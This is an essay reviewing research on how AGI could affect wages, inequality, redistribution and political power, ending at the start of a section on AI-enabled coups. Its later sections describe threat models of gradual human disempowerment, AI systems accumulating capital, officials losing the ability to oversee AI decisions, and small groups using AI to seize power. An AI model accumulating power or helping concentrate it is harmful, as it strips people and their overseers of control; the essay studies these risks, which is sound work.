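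In this model, machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Suppose AI ran the power stations and people did all the science. More computing power would increase the supply of electricity but not the number of scientists, so science would limit everything else until it became worthwhile to use machines there too. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people, but only because so many people can do it that their wages are too low to justify using computing power to replace them.

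This changes how people and machines combine. Before AGI they multiply each other's output, since a factory with nobody to run it produces nothing. Afterwards their contributions simply add up. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work,

output = A × (computing power + the computing it would take to replace all human workers)

where A is the output from one more unit of computing. Someone whose job would take 5 units to replace earns 5 × A, because hiring that person frees 5 units for use elsewhere. Once the economy reaches this point, adding computing power raises output but leaves the wage where it was.

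Suppose there are 100 such workers, worth 500 units of computing power between them, and the machines also have 500 units. Workers receive half of all income. If the machines' computing power grows to 49,500 units, output rises fiftyfold and the workers' share falls to 1%, although nobody's wage has changed. As computing power keeps growing, the labour share, the fraction of national income paid for work, tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that the world's computers could one day perform 10^54. The wages of eight billion people would then make up less than one part in a hundred trillion trillion of all income.

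In Restrepo's model, cheaper AI would not lower wages if its cost fell equally for all kinds of work. A September 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, on tests of mathematics, science and games. If the same fall applied to all work, replacing a worker would take a thirteenth of the computing, but each unit of computing would produce thirteen times as much, so the two changes would cancel out. Workers would lose if the cost of replacing them fell faster than the cost of replacing others.

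### Why average wages might rise

Restrepo also argues that average wages would be higher after AGI than before it. If 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would earn what they used to earn, as long as output there is proportional to the number of workers. A competitive economy already puts workers where they add the most, so the jobs they left must pay at least that much. The argument depends on workers always being able to go back to the old way of producing things.

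In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo's proof starts from an economy with no computing, but people today already work alongside computers, and some earn extra because they do the one part of a job that computers can't. In Restrepo's own model, this premium disappears once a machine can do that part. If computing power is scarce, machines spread slowly and total wages rise throughout the transition. If it is plentiful and each advance in AI software is used immediately, some people's wages drop suddenly, and total wages can fall too. Restrepo therefore gives a good reason why average wages could end above today's level, but does not prove that they would.

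A higher average also wouldn't show that most workers had gained. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy where AI can replace only some workers. Those workers' wages fall in absolute terms, while the wages of people who build AI rise faster than the economy grows. Everyone else's wages keep pace with the economy. In this model, the median worker's wage depends on how many people do work that AI can replace.

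Restrepo acknowledges another gap in the argument, which is that people in the zone without AI would have to outbid the AI economy for land and energy.

### The argument that wages fall below subsistence

Matthew Barnett's January 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is about this kind of scarcity. AGI amounts to a huge increase in the number of workers, and each additional worker adds less when they all share the same railways, factories and land. Better technology can outweigh the crowding, as it has since the Industrial Revolution. Barnett thinks it might do so for many years after AGI, but not forever. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, adding more machines lowers wages.

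Hunger used to put a floor under wages. When wages fell too low, people died, workers became scarce and wages recovered. AI would remove this floor, because a machine that needed less energy than a human body could keep working for less than a person needs to live on. Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage implies that people could still gain from trading with machines, but they might earn too little to buy food.

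Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. His argument supports an eventual fall much better than it supports either date, because he thinks technology is still far from its physical limits and the essay contains no calculation of when those limits would start to matter. He does not expect mass starvation. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicts that most people would become vastly better off while wages collapsed, because they would have other income. That outcome depends on who owns the machines and what governments redistribute.

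An example shows why Restrepo and Barnett reach such different conclusions. Suppose that 100 people farm 100 fields and that output equals 100 × √(workers × fields), which comes to 10,000. Under this formula, workers receive half of the output and landowners the other half, so each worker earns 50. A person needs 20 to live. Then suppose that 9,900 robots arrive, each as productive as a person.

| | People only | Robots arrive, land expands in step | Robots arrive, land stays fixed |
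|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, human and robot | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fields | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Output | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Wage per worker | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Human wages as a share of output | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

If the land expands, the robots don't lower people's wages. If it doesn't, output still rises tenfold, but the wage falls to a quarter of what a person needs. The labour share is 0.5% in both cases, so a collapse in the labour share doesn't show whether workers have become poorer. Technology could restore the wage to 50 only by making the whole economy ten times as productive.

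Restrepo replies that people as a group still gain when land is fixed. In the example, rents rise from 5,000 to 50,000 while human wages fall from 5,000 to 500, so the two together rise from 10,000 to 50,500. But someone who owns no field loses nine-tenths of their income.

Landowners get half of all income in the example, far more than they would in a modern economy. The economist Philip Trammell points out in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that natural resources now take only a small share of output. If their share were a tenth and everything else grew along with the workforce, a hundredfold increase in workers would cut a wage of 50 to about 32. The workforce would have to grow nearly 10,000-fold to push the wage below 20. But land's share could rise if machines could make everything except land and still needed it, because landowners could then charge more and more.

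Trammell also describes how wages could fall even if no resource were in fixed supply. Investors can put their money into tools for human workers or into factories that need no workers. If the factories improve much faster than the tools, investors will move their money to the factories, and people will have fewer tools to work with. Wages don't fall if the two technologies improve at a similar pace. Competition for land and energy is the main reason the forecasts differ, but competition for investment could lower wages similarly, and much sooner.

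### How the speed of automation matters

Both arguments are mainly about where wages end up. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study how wages could change along the way. They treat every job as a bundle of small tasks and assume that machines take over the tasks needing the least computing first. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but lowers them by crowding workers into the remaining tasks. Investment gives each worker more equipment and raises the value of work only people can do. In their model, whether wages rise or fall depends on whether investment keeps up with automation.

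| Scenario | Tasks that machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | All of them, within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| AGI in 5 years | All of them, within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
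| Burst of automation | Many at first, then the rest slowly | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, wages fall by nearly two-thirds in the collapse. That figure deserves little weight, because Trammell shows that an equally reasonable way of setting up the calculation could produce almost any final wage. Trammell also reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the method he and Suh used.

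Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that accounts for a tenth of output, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and after 25 years human labour is no longer scarce. When they instead let machines automate research, technology improves so fast that wages eventually rise steeply, though workers receive a shrinking share of output. They did not combine the two. A singularity would probably involve both, so what people earned would depend partly on which came first. If research speeds up long before land and energy run short, a generation might earn record wages before pay fell.

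Society could also choose to keep some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers, and they calculate that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Restrepo doubts that people would insist on a human for most work, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Athletes are a better case, as Thompson and colleagues note, because spectators care that the struggle is human. But it's hard to see how sport and religion could employ billions of people unless those with money spent much of it on human company.

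Governments might slow automation across the whole economy. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, a government that wanted the fastest possible wage growth would begin slowing automation in year 14. Wages would then keep rising. The economy would give up little output at first, but eventually almost all of what it could have produced.

Computing may not grow as quickly as these models assume. Thompson and colleagues show that annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. They also cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do. It found that employing people would stay cheaper for many of these jobs for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The 13-fold annual fall in the cost of AI performance is much faster, but it applies to tests and leaves out the cost of installing a system in a bakery or a warehouse.

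### What economists forecast

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and asked how likely each was. On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance. The survey closed before the advances of summer 2026, so economists might well give a higher figure now.

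The economists also forecast the American economy in 2050, both overall and assuming rapid AI progress to 2030. These are their median answers.

| | Recent level | 2050, overall forecast | 2050, after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in output | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Labour share of output | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |
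| Median household income, in 2023 dollars | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

US wealth was last this concentrated in 1939, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same study. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in labour force participation to AI, or about 10 million jobs. Much of the rest reflects an ageing population. Economists expected unemployment of only 6% even after rapid progress, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed.

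The income forecast bears most directly on whether most people would be worse off. Economists expected a median household income of $91,864 after slow AI progress, the survey's closest scenario to a world without superintelligence. They expected about 9% more after rapid progress, which would leave the typical household better off. The AI experts' forecast for rapid progress was lower, at $95,000. But household income includes pensions, government benefits and returns on investments, so the forecast doesn't show that people could live on their wages. The typical household also wouldn't get a proportional share of the growth, since rapid progress makes the economy 25% larger by 2050 than in the overall forecast, but the median income only 7% higher.

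The economists' typical 80% interval for labour force participation after rapid progress was wide, from 45.5% to 61%. They disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 121 took part. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave some answers more weight to correct for this.

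The survey's "rapid progress" scenario is impressive but falls short of a singularity. AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, shortens years of research to months or days, writes prize-winning novels and runs a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots do household chores faster than most people. But humans still set the overall direction, and an AI system only has to match the cost of a human professional, whereas in the wage models it can become far cheaper. The scenario also stops in 2030 and doesn't include AI improving itself beyond anyone's control. Respondents had to guess what twenty more years would bring, and the researchers reminded them that regulation and social norms could delay the use of AI. Growth of 3.5% a year is also far below Korinek and Suh's 18%. The survey is useful evidence about a world with excellent AI, but it doesn't show what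 happens to wages when machines surpass people at everything.

### A pause that lasted sixty years

Workers in Britain's Industrial Revolution eventually got most of the benefit from new machines, but their pay first lagged behind output for longer than most working lives. In 2009 the economic historian Robert Allen named this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in the 1840s. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for changes in prices) rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Over the whole 120 years, output per worker grew about 2.8-fold and real wages 2.5-fold.

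Historians dispute the wage figures. Allen relied on an index by Charles Feinstein, who found very little improvement before the middle of the nineteenth century. Gregory Clark measured the cost of living differently and found that real wages rose considerably faster. Allen answered that an index combining the best parts of both came out close to Feinstein's. Most estimates also rely on a day's pay and a guess at how many days people worked. In 2019, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf looked instead at workers hired by the year and concluded that the usual estimates assume too short a working year for the industrial period, and so understate what people earned. If they are right, workers' incomes rose more than Allen's figures suggest, though part of the gain came from giving up free time.

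Even on Allen's figures, average wages rose slowly, so Engels' pause is a precedent for stagnation rather than for wages below subsistence. But some workers did much worse than average, such as the handloom weavers, whose pay fell for decades as power looms spread.

The pause ended for a reason that may not apply to AGI. In Allen's explanation, the new technology made capital scarce and profits high. Owners reinvested the profits, and the growing stock of factories and railways eventually raised the demand for workers. Wages follow the same course in Korinek and Suh's scenario of a burst of automation, collapsing and then recovering once investment catches up. This recovery depends on capital needing workers. If AGI could run the new factories without them, reinvested profits would buy more machines without raising the demand for workers, and the British experience gives no reason to expect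 wages to catch up.

### Signs in the job market

Early studies, which Karger and colleagues review up to early 2026, disagree about whether AI has begun to push people out of work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers, with little effect on older workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether their employers had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Gimbel and colleagues found that the overall mix of occupations in America had hardly changed.

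Employment in the American sectors most exposed to AI had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but Davis found that wages in those sectors had not fallen. Brynjolfsson and colleagues even found wages rising in the exposed occupations. This would make sense if firms were keeping experienced people and hiring fewer beginners. That would be bad for graduates, but very different from the general fall in wages that Barnett predicts.

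Larger effects could still arrive within a few years. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case where American output is 32% higher by 2030 and wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI. In its mildest scenario, the effects on wages are still small in 2030.

The number of machine workers could also grow very quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using smaller ones. The American labour force is about 167 million people. An agent that can do only parts of a job does not yet count as another worker in Barnett's sense. But if agents learned to do whole jobs, employers could add the equivalent of a large country's workforce in a year or two, whereas British investment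 took sixty years to catch up with the machines of the Industrial Revolution.

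## Would people who own little share in the gains?

Many of the people who build AI think it will leave most others economically worse off. The journalist Jasmine Sun described their fears in an April 2026 New York Times essay, *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* She drew on more than 50 interviews, according to her follow-up post, *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* (Sun, 2026), and reported that most people she knew in the industry thought "the median person is screwed".

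According to the theory of the "permanent underclass", people have only a few years left to build wealth before AI and robots can replace all human labour. After that, the owners of capital would stay rich and everyone else would live on welfare with no way to improve their position. People in the industry were even gloomier in private but sounded optimistic once Sun turned on her microphone, so their gloom is probably not marketing.

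Most economists do not expect such an outcome. David Autor of MIT told Sun that new industries would arise to meet new wants, noting that our ancestors could not have imagined flight attendants. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, expect AI to change which kinds of expertise are valuable, though they also consider a future in which human labour is obsolete. The economics blogger Noah Smith goes further in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, arguing from comparative advantage that most people could have well-paid jobs even if AI were better at every task. The Economic Policy Institute, in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, blames slow wage growth on policies that weakened workers' bargaining power.

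These objections give some reason to hope that wages will hold up, but they aren't conclusive. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that a labour market can keep people employed and still become worse for them. And bargaining power helps workers only as long as employers need them.

### Why ownership would decide incomes

Talent is hard to buy today. Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin in 2000, two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and it had more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX became by far the more successful rocket company. If AI could do the engineering as well as the best engineer, an investor could rent thousands of copies of it. Talented people without money would then lose their usual way of earning it.

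In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel turn this idea into a theory of inequality. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, wealth keeps concentrating unless wars or strong redistribution interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so when the rich bought more hammers, each hammer earned less and workers earned more. But if robots can use the hammers, this correction stops.

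Wealth is much more unequal than pay. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. Poorer families who have wealth often have it in a house, and a cheap house is of little use to an automated economy.

Small differences in saving would then lead to large differences in wealth. Suppose two families start equally rich and earn 20% a year on their capital. The first spends a quarter of that income and the second spends half, so their fortunes grow by 15% and 10% a year. After 50 years, the first family is nine times as rich as the second. The rich can also invest in companies that don't sell shares to the public. In the United States, such companies' share of corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

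Trammell and Patel predict inequality rather than poverty. They allow that wages might even be very high after full automation. Their theory assumes that machines can substitute well for workers throughout the economy, and that capital keeps earning a good return however much of it there is.

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts the second assumption. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), from his newsletter Economic Forces, he points out that investors stop adding machines when the return no longer covers the machines' loss of value plus a reward for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and investors want 3% on top, the next machine must earn 33% a year. If the return falls below that, capital stops growing, perhaps when its owners receive 70% or 80% of all income.

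Albrecht is right that the labour share needn't fall to zero, but if owners of capital received 80% of income, someone without capital would still miss most of the gains. Hardware loses value quickly because the same money soon buys a better chip, so the supply of useful computing could keep growing even as existing chips lose value.

### Would the owners keep what they own?

The programmer Fernando Borretti thinks even buying AI shares would not save anyone. In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, he compares the future economy to a pyramid. AI systems and robots at the base do all the work, the state at the top enforces property rights, and the owners are a thin layer in the middle that nobody needs. In a war, the state would want their factories. Governments today have a reason not to seize businesses, because people work less hard if they expect the state to take what they make.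 That reason would not apply to aligned AI, which would go straight back to work for its new owner.

Owners could also lose their property to AI systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Dos Capital* that if the law let AI systems own capital, they would invest it better than people and end up with nearly all of it. He quotes Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law against a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

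Borretti concedes that his argument depends on the rich having little political power, which makes it weak for the next few years. Sun cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysis which found that AI-related investment accounted for 39% of American economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025. The government therefore has a strong interest in keeping investors happy. Borretti's argument becomes more persuasive once AI companies can run without their investors and managers.

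For people who own little, however, expropriation would mainly change who decides their income. Like the previous owners, a government that seized the AI companies could pay everyone generously or pay them nothing.

### What would sharing cost?

Giving $500,000 to each of the world's 8 billion people would cost $4 quadrillion, more than thirty times what the world now produces in a year. American billionaires together own roughly $6 trillion, so if they gave away 1% of it, each person would get about $7.50. Their wealth would have to grow almost 70,000-fold before 1% of it could pay for $500,000 each.

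That is only about 16 doublings, however, because 2^16 is 65,536. How long this would take depends on how fast their wealth grows.

| Growth of billionaires' wealth | Time to double | Time until 1% is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% a year, economists' forecast for output after rapid AI progress | 20 years | about 320 years |
| 18% a year, as output eventually grows in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios | 4 years | about 67 years |
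| Doubling every year | 1 year | 16 years |
| Doubling every three months | 3 months | 4 years |

Giving away such a small part of the wealth is therefore enough only if something close to a singularity happens. In an ordinary boom, governments would have to redistribute much more. The world's households own roughly $500 trillion. If 10% of that went into the gift, wealth would need to grow only 80-fold, which would take about 27 years at 18% a year.

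Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds the fear of an underclass silly for similar reasons. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he describes a future where oligarchs capture everything as a narrow possibility between annihilation and plenty. He thinks ordinary people would be fine even then. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so Alexander argues that at worst a person would own a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

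*Open Thread 415*, a follow-up on the same blog, gives more serious numbers. If the economy grows 100-fold, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. People with no savings could stay as well off as they are now if 1% of all wealth went to them. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. Alexander admits that workers in the first industries AI affects might have a very bad time before this growth arrives.

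His example of the $25,000 investor leaves out the 42% of Americans who owned no shares in 2022. The arithmetic shows that sharing would be cheap, but people might still not share. Rich countries could already afford to end extreme poverty, but the United States closed its main foreign aid agency in 2025. The historian Walter Scheidel found that large falls in inequality have almost always followed mass warfare, revolution, state collapse or plague. However, none of those societies could have made everyone rich by giving up 1% of its wealth.

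Where people live matters too, because most of the 25% that the American government redistributes goes to Americans. Prices also matter, because growth can make more medicine and houses but not more beaches, and people with a million times as much money will outbid everyone else for beaches. If machines also competed with people for land and energy, $500,000 would buy far less than it does today.

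Some people would also mind being so far below the richest. Mowshowitz would be delighted to have a thousand times his present wealth and never age, even if other people owned galaxies. Patel finds inequality on that scale hard to justify, even if everyone could have $10 million a year. Mowshowitz has the stronger argument about comfort, but he accepts that people are often right to fear inequality because wealth can buy power.

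### Countries without leading AI companies

Nearly four in five people live outside the United States and China, the two countries with leading AI companies. Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that people elsewhere have more to fear than the worried AI workers of San Francisco. American voters can elect a government that taxes AI companies, slows automation or shuts the companies down, but voters in Brazil or Italy have no such control over companies in California. Cheaper AI-made products and AI-assisted crime would still reach those countries.

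They might also have to wait for the best models. In April 2026, Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to selected organisations, all in the United States. The American government objected when the company wanted to widen access, citing security and a shortage of computing power. In June the government used export controls to cut off global access to Claude Fable 5. The model returned on July 1, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, but other governments had learned how easily they could lose it. Leicht expects more restrictions, because they also make it harder for foreign rivals to copy a model by training on its answers.

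A two-month delay would hardly matter to a school using an AI tutor, but it could matter a great deal where a system's value depends on how much better it is than an opponent's. A bank might be under attack by criminals with a newer model, for example, or a trading firm's competitors might have one.

Leicht is most worried about "middle powers", countries with a lot to lose, such as Japan and those of western Europe. They might try to become self-sufficient by favouring local AI models, first in government purchasing and then by regulating American ones out of the market. Firms forced to use worse AI would need protection from foreign competitors, and then their suppliers would need it too. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries and later competed successfully abroad, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time, whereas a country that protected itself from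 an AI boom would be growing more slowly.

Life on this periphery would still improve at about the pace people are used to. So a middle power might lose influence without its people becoming poorer than they would have been without superintelligence. This changes if foreign AI destroys the country's export industries, or if the country can't defend itself against others with better AI.

Poorer countries could lose more than rich ones. For the past 75 years they have grown faster on average, because imported machines and methods made their workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or end once machines can run without workers. A factory owner would have little reason to choose Bangladesh for its labour if robots could do the work in Texas.

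Suppose a poor country's income would have grown by 5% a year without superintelligence, more than quadrupling in 30 years. If superintelligence cuts that growth to 2%, income rises by only about 80%. People there would be better off than today but less than half as rich as they would have been. Selling minerals would rarely make up for this, since natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income and foreigners own much of the resources in poor countries.

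Cheap medicines, software and machines from abroad might make up for poorer countries' losses, because a country can use an invention without having paid for the research. But the danger to these countries deserves more attention than the fate of well-paid programmers. About two-thirds of humanity live in poor and middle-income countries other than China, so most people in the world could lose even if every American gained.

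### Who would the remedies reach?

AI companies have proposed remedies themselves. In 2021 Sam Altman suggested taxing land and shares in AI companies, and warned that most people would otherwise end up worse off. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed higher taxes on capital gains and a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies. When Sun asked which bills the company supported, it gave no examples. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggested insuring workers against wage cuts and rewarding employers who avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would add investment accounts for everyone or a basic income paid for by taxing AI companies or capital gains.

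The closest existing schemes are mostly small, and governments created them for other reasons.

| Remedy | Whom it would reach | Similar schemes in force by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital | Usually residents of the country that collects it | Annual wealth taxes in Norway, Spain and Switzerland |
| Tax on AI companies or computing | Residents of countries with data centres or paying customers | French and British taxes on the local revenue of large digital companies |
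| Public ownership fund | Citizens of the country or state that owns it | Norway's oil fund; Alaska's fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend |
| Basic income | Everyone in the country that pays it, with or without savings | Marshall Islands, about $200 a quarter for each resident citizen since November 2025 |
| Investment accounts | Only people who get an account | United States, $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028 |

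None of these schemes comes close to replacing wages. Taxes on AI computing and public funds built from AI companies' shares were still proposals in mid-2026. A basic income would reach the most people within a country, but the Democratic pollster David Shor told AI workers that American voters dislike it and prefer guaranteed jobs. Guaranteed jobs would be hard to distinguish from a basic income if machines did the work better.

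Trammell and Patel favour a global tax on capital that rises with wealth. It would have to be global because investors can move their capital to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has the same amount in two countries and starts reinvesting all earnings from both in the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5% a year, the investor will have twice as much there as in the other country after a little over eight years. If capital earns 100% a year, this will take less than a year.

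Albrecht objects that even a global tax would discourage people from saving, so firms would have fewer machines and wages would fall. This would be a serious harm while most people still live on wages, though a government can use the revenue to compensate workers. It matters much less once most people no longer live on wages. The economist Tom Holden, whom Mowshowitz quotes, would tax consumption instead, which leaves investment untaxed. Trammell and Patel answer that the rich could wait for a government with lower taxes before spending.

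Unlike a tax, a public fund can own shares in foreign companies. Norway has no leading AI company, but its fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including large stakes in American technology firms. The fund is worth around $2 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Such a fund is the best available answer to Leicht for a country that can afford one. Poor countries mostly can't, and a fund that buys only listed shares misses companies that stay private. Nick Bostrom has proposed merging the leading AI projects into a few publicly traded companies, regulated like utilities, which would at least let foreigners with savings buy shares.

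Countries without AI companies could also tax the AI services their residents buy. Canada had a similar tax on digital companies, mostly American ones, and dropped it in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Smaller and poorer countries would find such pressure even harder to resist, and if they gave in, their people would depend on foreign generosity.

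## Would ordinary people keep any power?

A tax on AI companies or a public fund protects people only as long as they can make governments keep it. They can do this partly because they vote and partly because others need them. States depend on taxes from their work, companies want them as workers and customers, and rulers can do little without soldiers and officials. Superintelligence could end this need even if people kept the right to vote.

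### How people could lose influence without a rebellion

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues named this danger "gradual disempowerment". They argue that it could happen without any AI system seizing power by force or even disobeying an instruction. They also published this argument as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

People steer economies, cultures and states through deliberate choices, such as purchases and votes. These systems also serve people because they can't run without human work, attention and consent. A government that let its workers starve would soon have no tax revenue. If AI can do the work, people can still make their choices, but others have much less reason to respect those choices.

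Companies replace staff with cheaper AI systems and then replace managers too, because a firm that waits for human approval is slower than its rivals. As wages shrink, people account for a smaller share of spending and have less influence over what companies make. If household spending fell from 60% of all demand to 5%, most companies would design their products for other companies, such as operators of data centres, and few would compete to make better food or houses.

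Culture has always depended on people to create and pass on stories, fashions and beliefs, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. AI systems could soon write most of what people read and become the friends they talk to. Harmful ideas could then spread widely as long as they held people's attention.

A state that taxes AI profits doesn't need a productive population, and one whose police and clerks are AI systems needs little cooperation from anybody. Elections might continue while AI systems draft the laws, explain them to politicians and advise voters on them.

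People have often used one kind of influence to strengthen another. Strikers helped win the vote, for example, and voters won limits on the working day. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose all these kinds of influence at once, and that each loss will speed up the others. Rich AI companies can pay for lobbyists and friendly media. Voters who love their AI companions may want to give AI systems more responsibility. Laws that favour automation then make the companies richer still.

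Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual AI systems isn't enough, because a system that lobbies against a tax on its owner is perfectly aligned with that owner. They say nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. They also think the process could end in human extinction, because keeping people alive takes resources that others would want. That is the weakest step in the argument, because a very rich economy could keep everyone alive at little cost.

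Mowshowitz, who supports the argument in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, points out that the disempowerment would be gradual only compared with a sudden takeover and might not take many years.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could happen inside a government. Public outrage centres on a few issues, which makes human debate look like a poor way to decide things. Officials hand more decisions to AI and lose the skill to make those decisions themselves. Eventually they can't tell when the AI is wrong, so they can't take the decisions back, although people still vote and officials still hold their posts. Organisations can keep their skills if they want to. Airlines, for instance, make pilots practise flying by hand. But airlines know that everyone would notice a crash, while a ministry might not notice its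 own loss of skill for years.

### Do governments neglect people they don't need?

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future with AGI to states that get much of their money from oil or minerals rather than from their citizens' work. Many of these countries have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". A government that taxes wages gains from good schools and fair courts because they make its people more productive, while one that sells oil needs only enough workers and roads to get the oil to a port.

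The intelligence curse would give every government and company this incentive. Drago and Laine argue that even if parents always want human teachers, as people often say they will, the state would have no financial reason to pay for the schools.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, makes a similar argument from history. Industrial countries built public schooling, pensions and unemployment insurance partly to head off socialist revolutions. If the rich no longer needed workers or soldiers, they would have a reason to undo these reforms and no reason to support a basic income. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, whereas Drago and Laine consider it the default.

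Oil states have turned out very differently from one another. Drago and Laine's best comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, comes from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under a single autocrat. Between 1995 and 2014, both earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did.

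Norway was protected instead by having been a stable democracy with an honest civil service long before it found oil. Its citizens now own one of the world's largest investment funds. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already fairly democratic did not.

Political scientists still disagree about whether the resource curse exists. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries as far back as 1800 and concluded in 2011 that oil and minerals do not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries and began keeping most of the profits. If Andersen and Ross are right, the political danger depends on who collects the money, and a country could reduce it by paying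 AI revenue directly to citizens.

The oil states also show that usefulness matters less than Drago and Laine suggest. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates could run their oil and gas industries without most of their own citizens, yet those citizens live very well. Foreigners, who make up nearly nine-tenths of the residents and do most of the work, get far less. Good treatment there depended more on citizenship than on economic usefulness. This is encouraging for people in countries that tax leading AI companies, but people elsewhere would have neither a useful job to offer those countries nor a citizen's claim on them.

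No oil state is a full test, however. Norway gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil, so its government still needs people who work. Oil will also run out or lose its market, which gives rulers a reason to educate their people for other industries, as Saudi Arabia is now trying to do. AI would keep improving, so rulers who relied on it would lack that reason. Drago and Laine also expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to make revolts hopeless, which would remove the threat that helped Omanis. These differences make the intelligence curse a serious danger in dictatorships, but the evidence from oil gives considerable hope for established democracies, provided that their institutions survive the transition.

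### How a few people could seize power

A small group might destroy those institutions on purpose. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how AI could make this easier.

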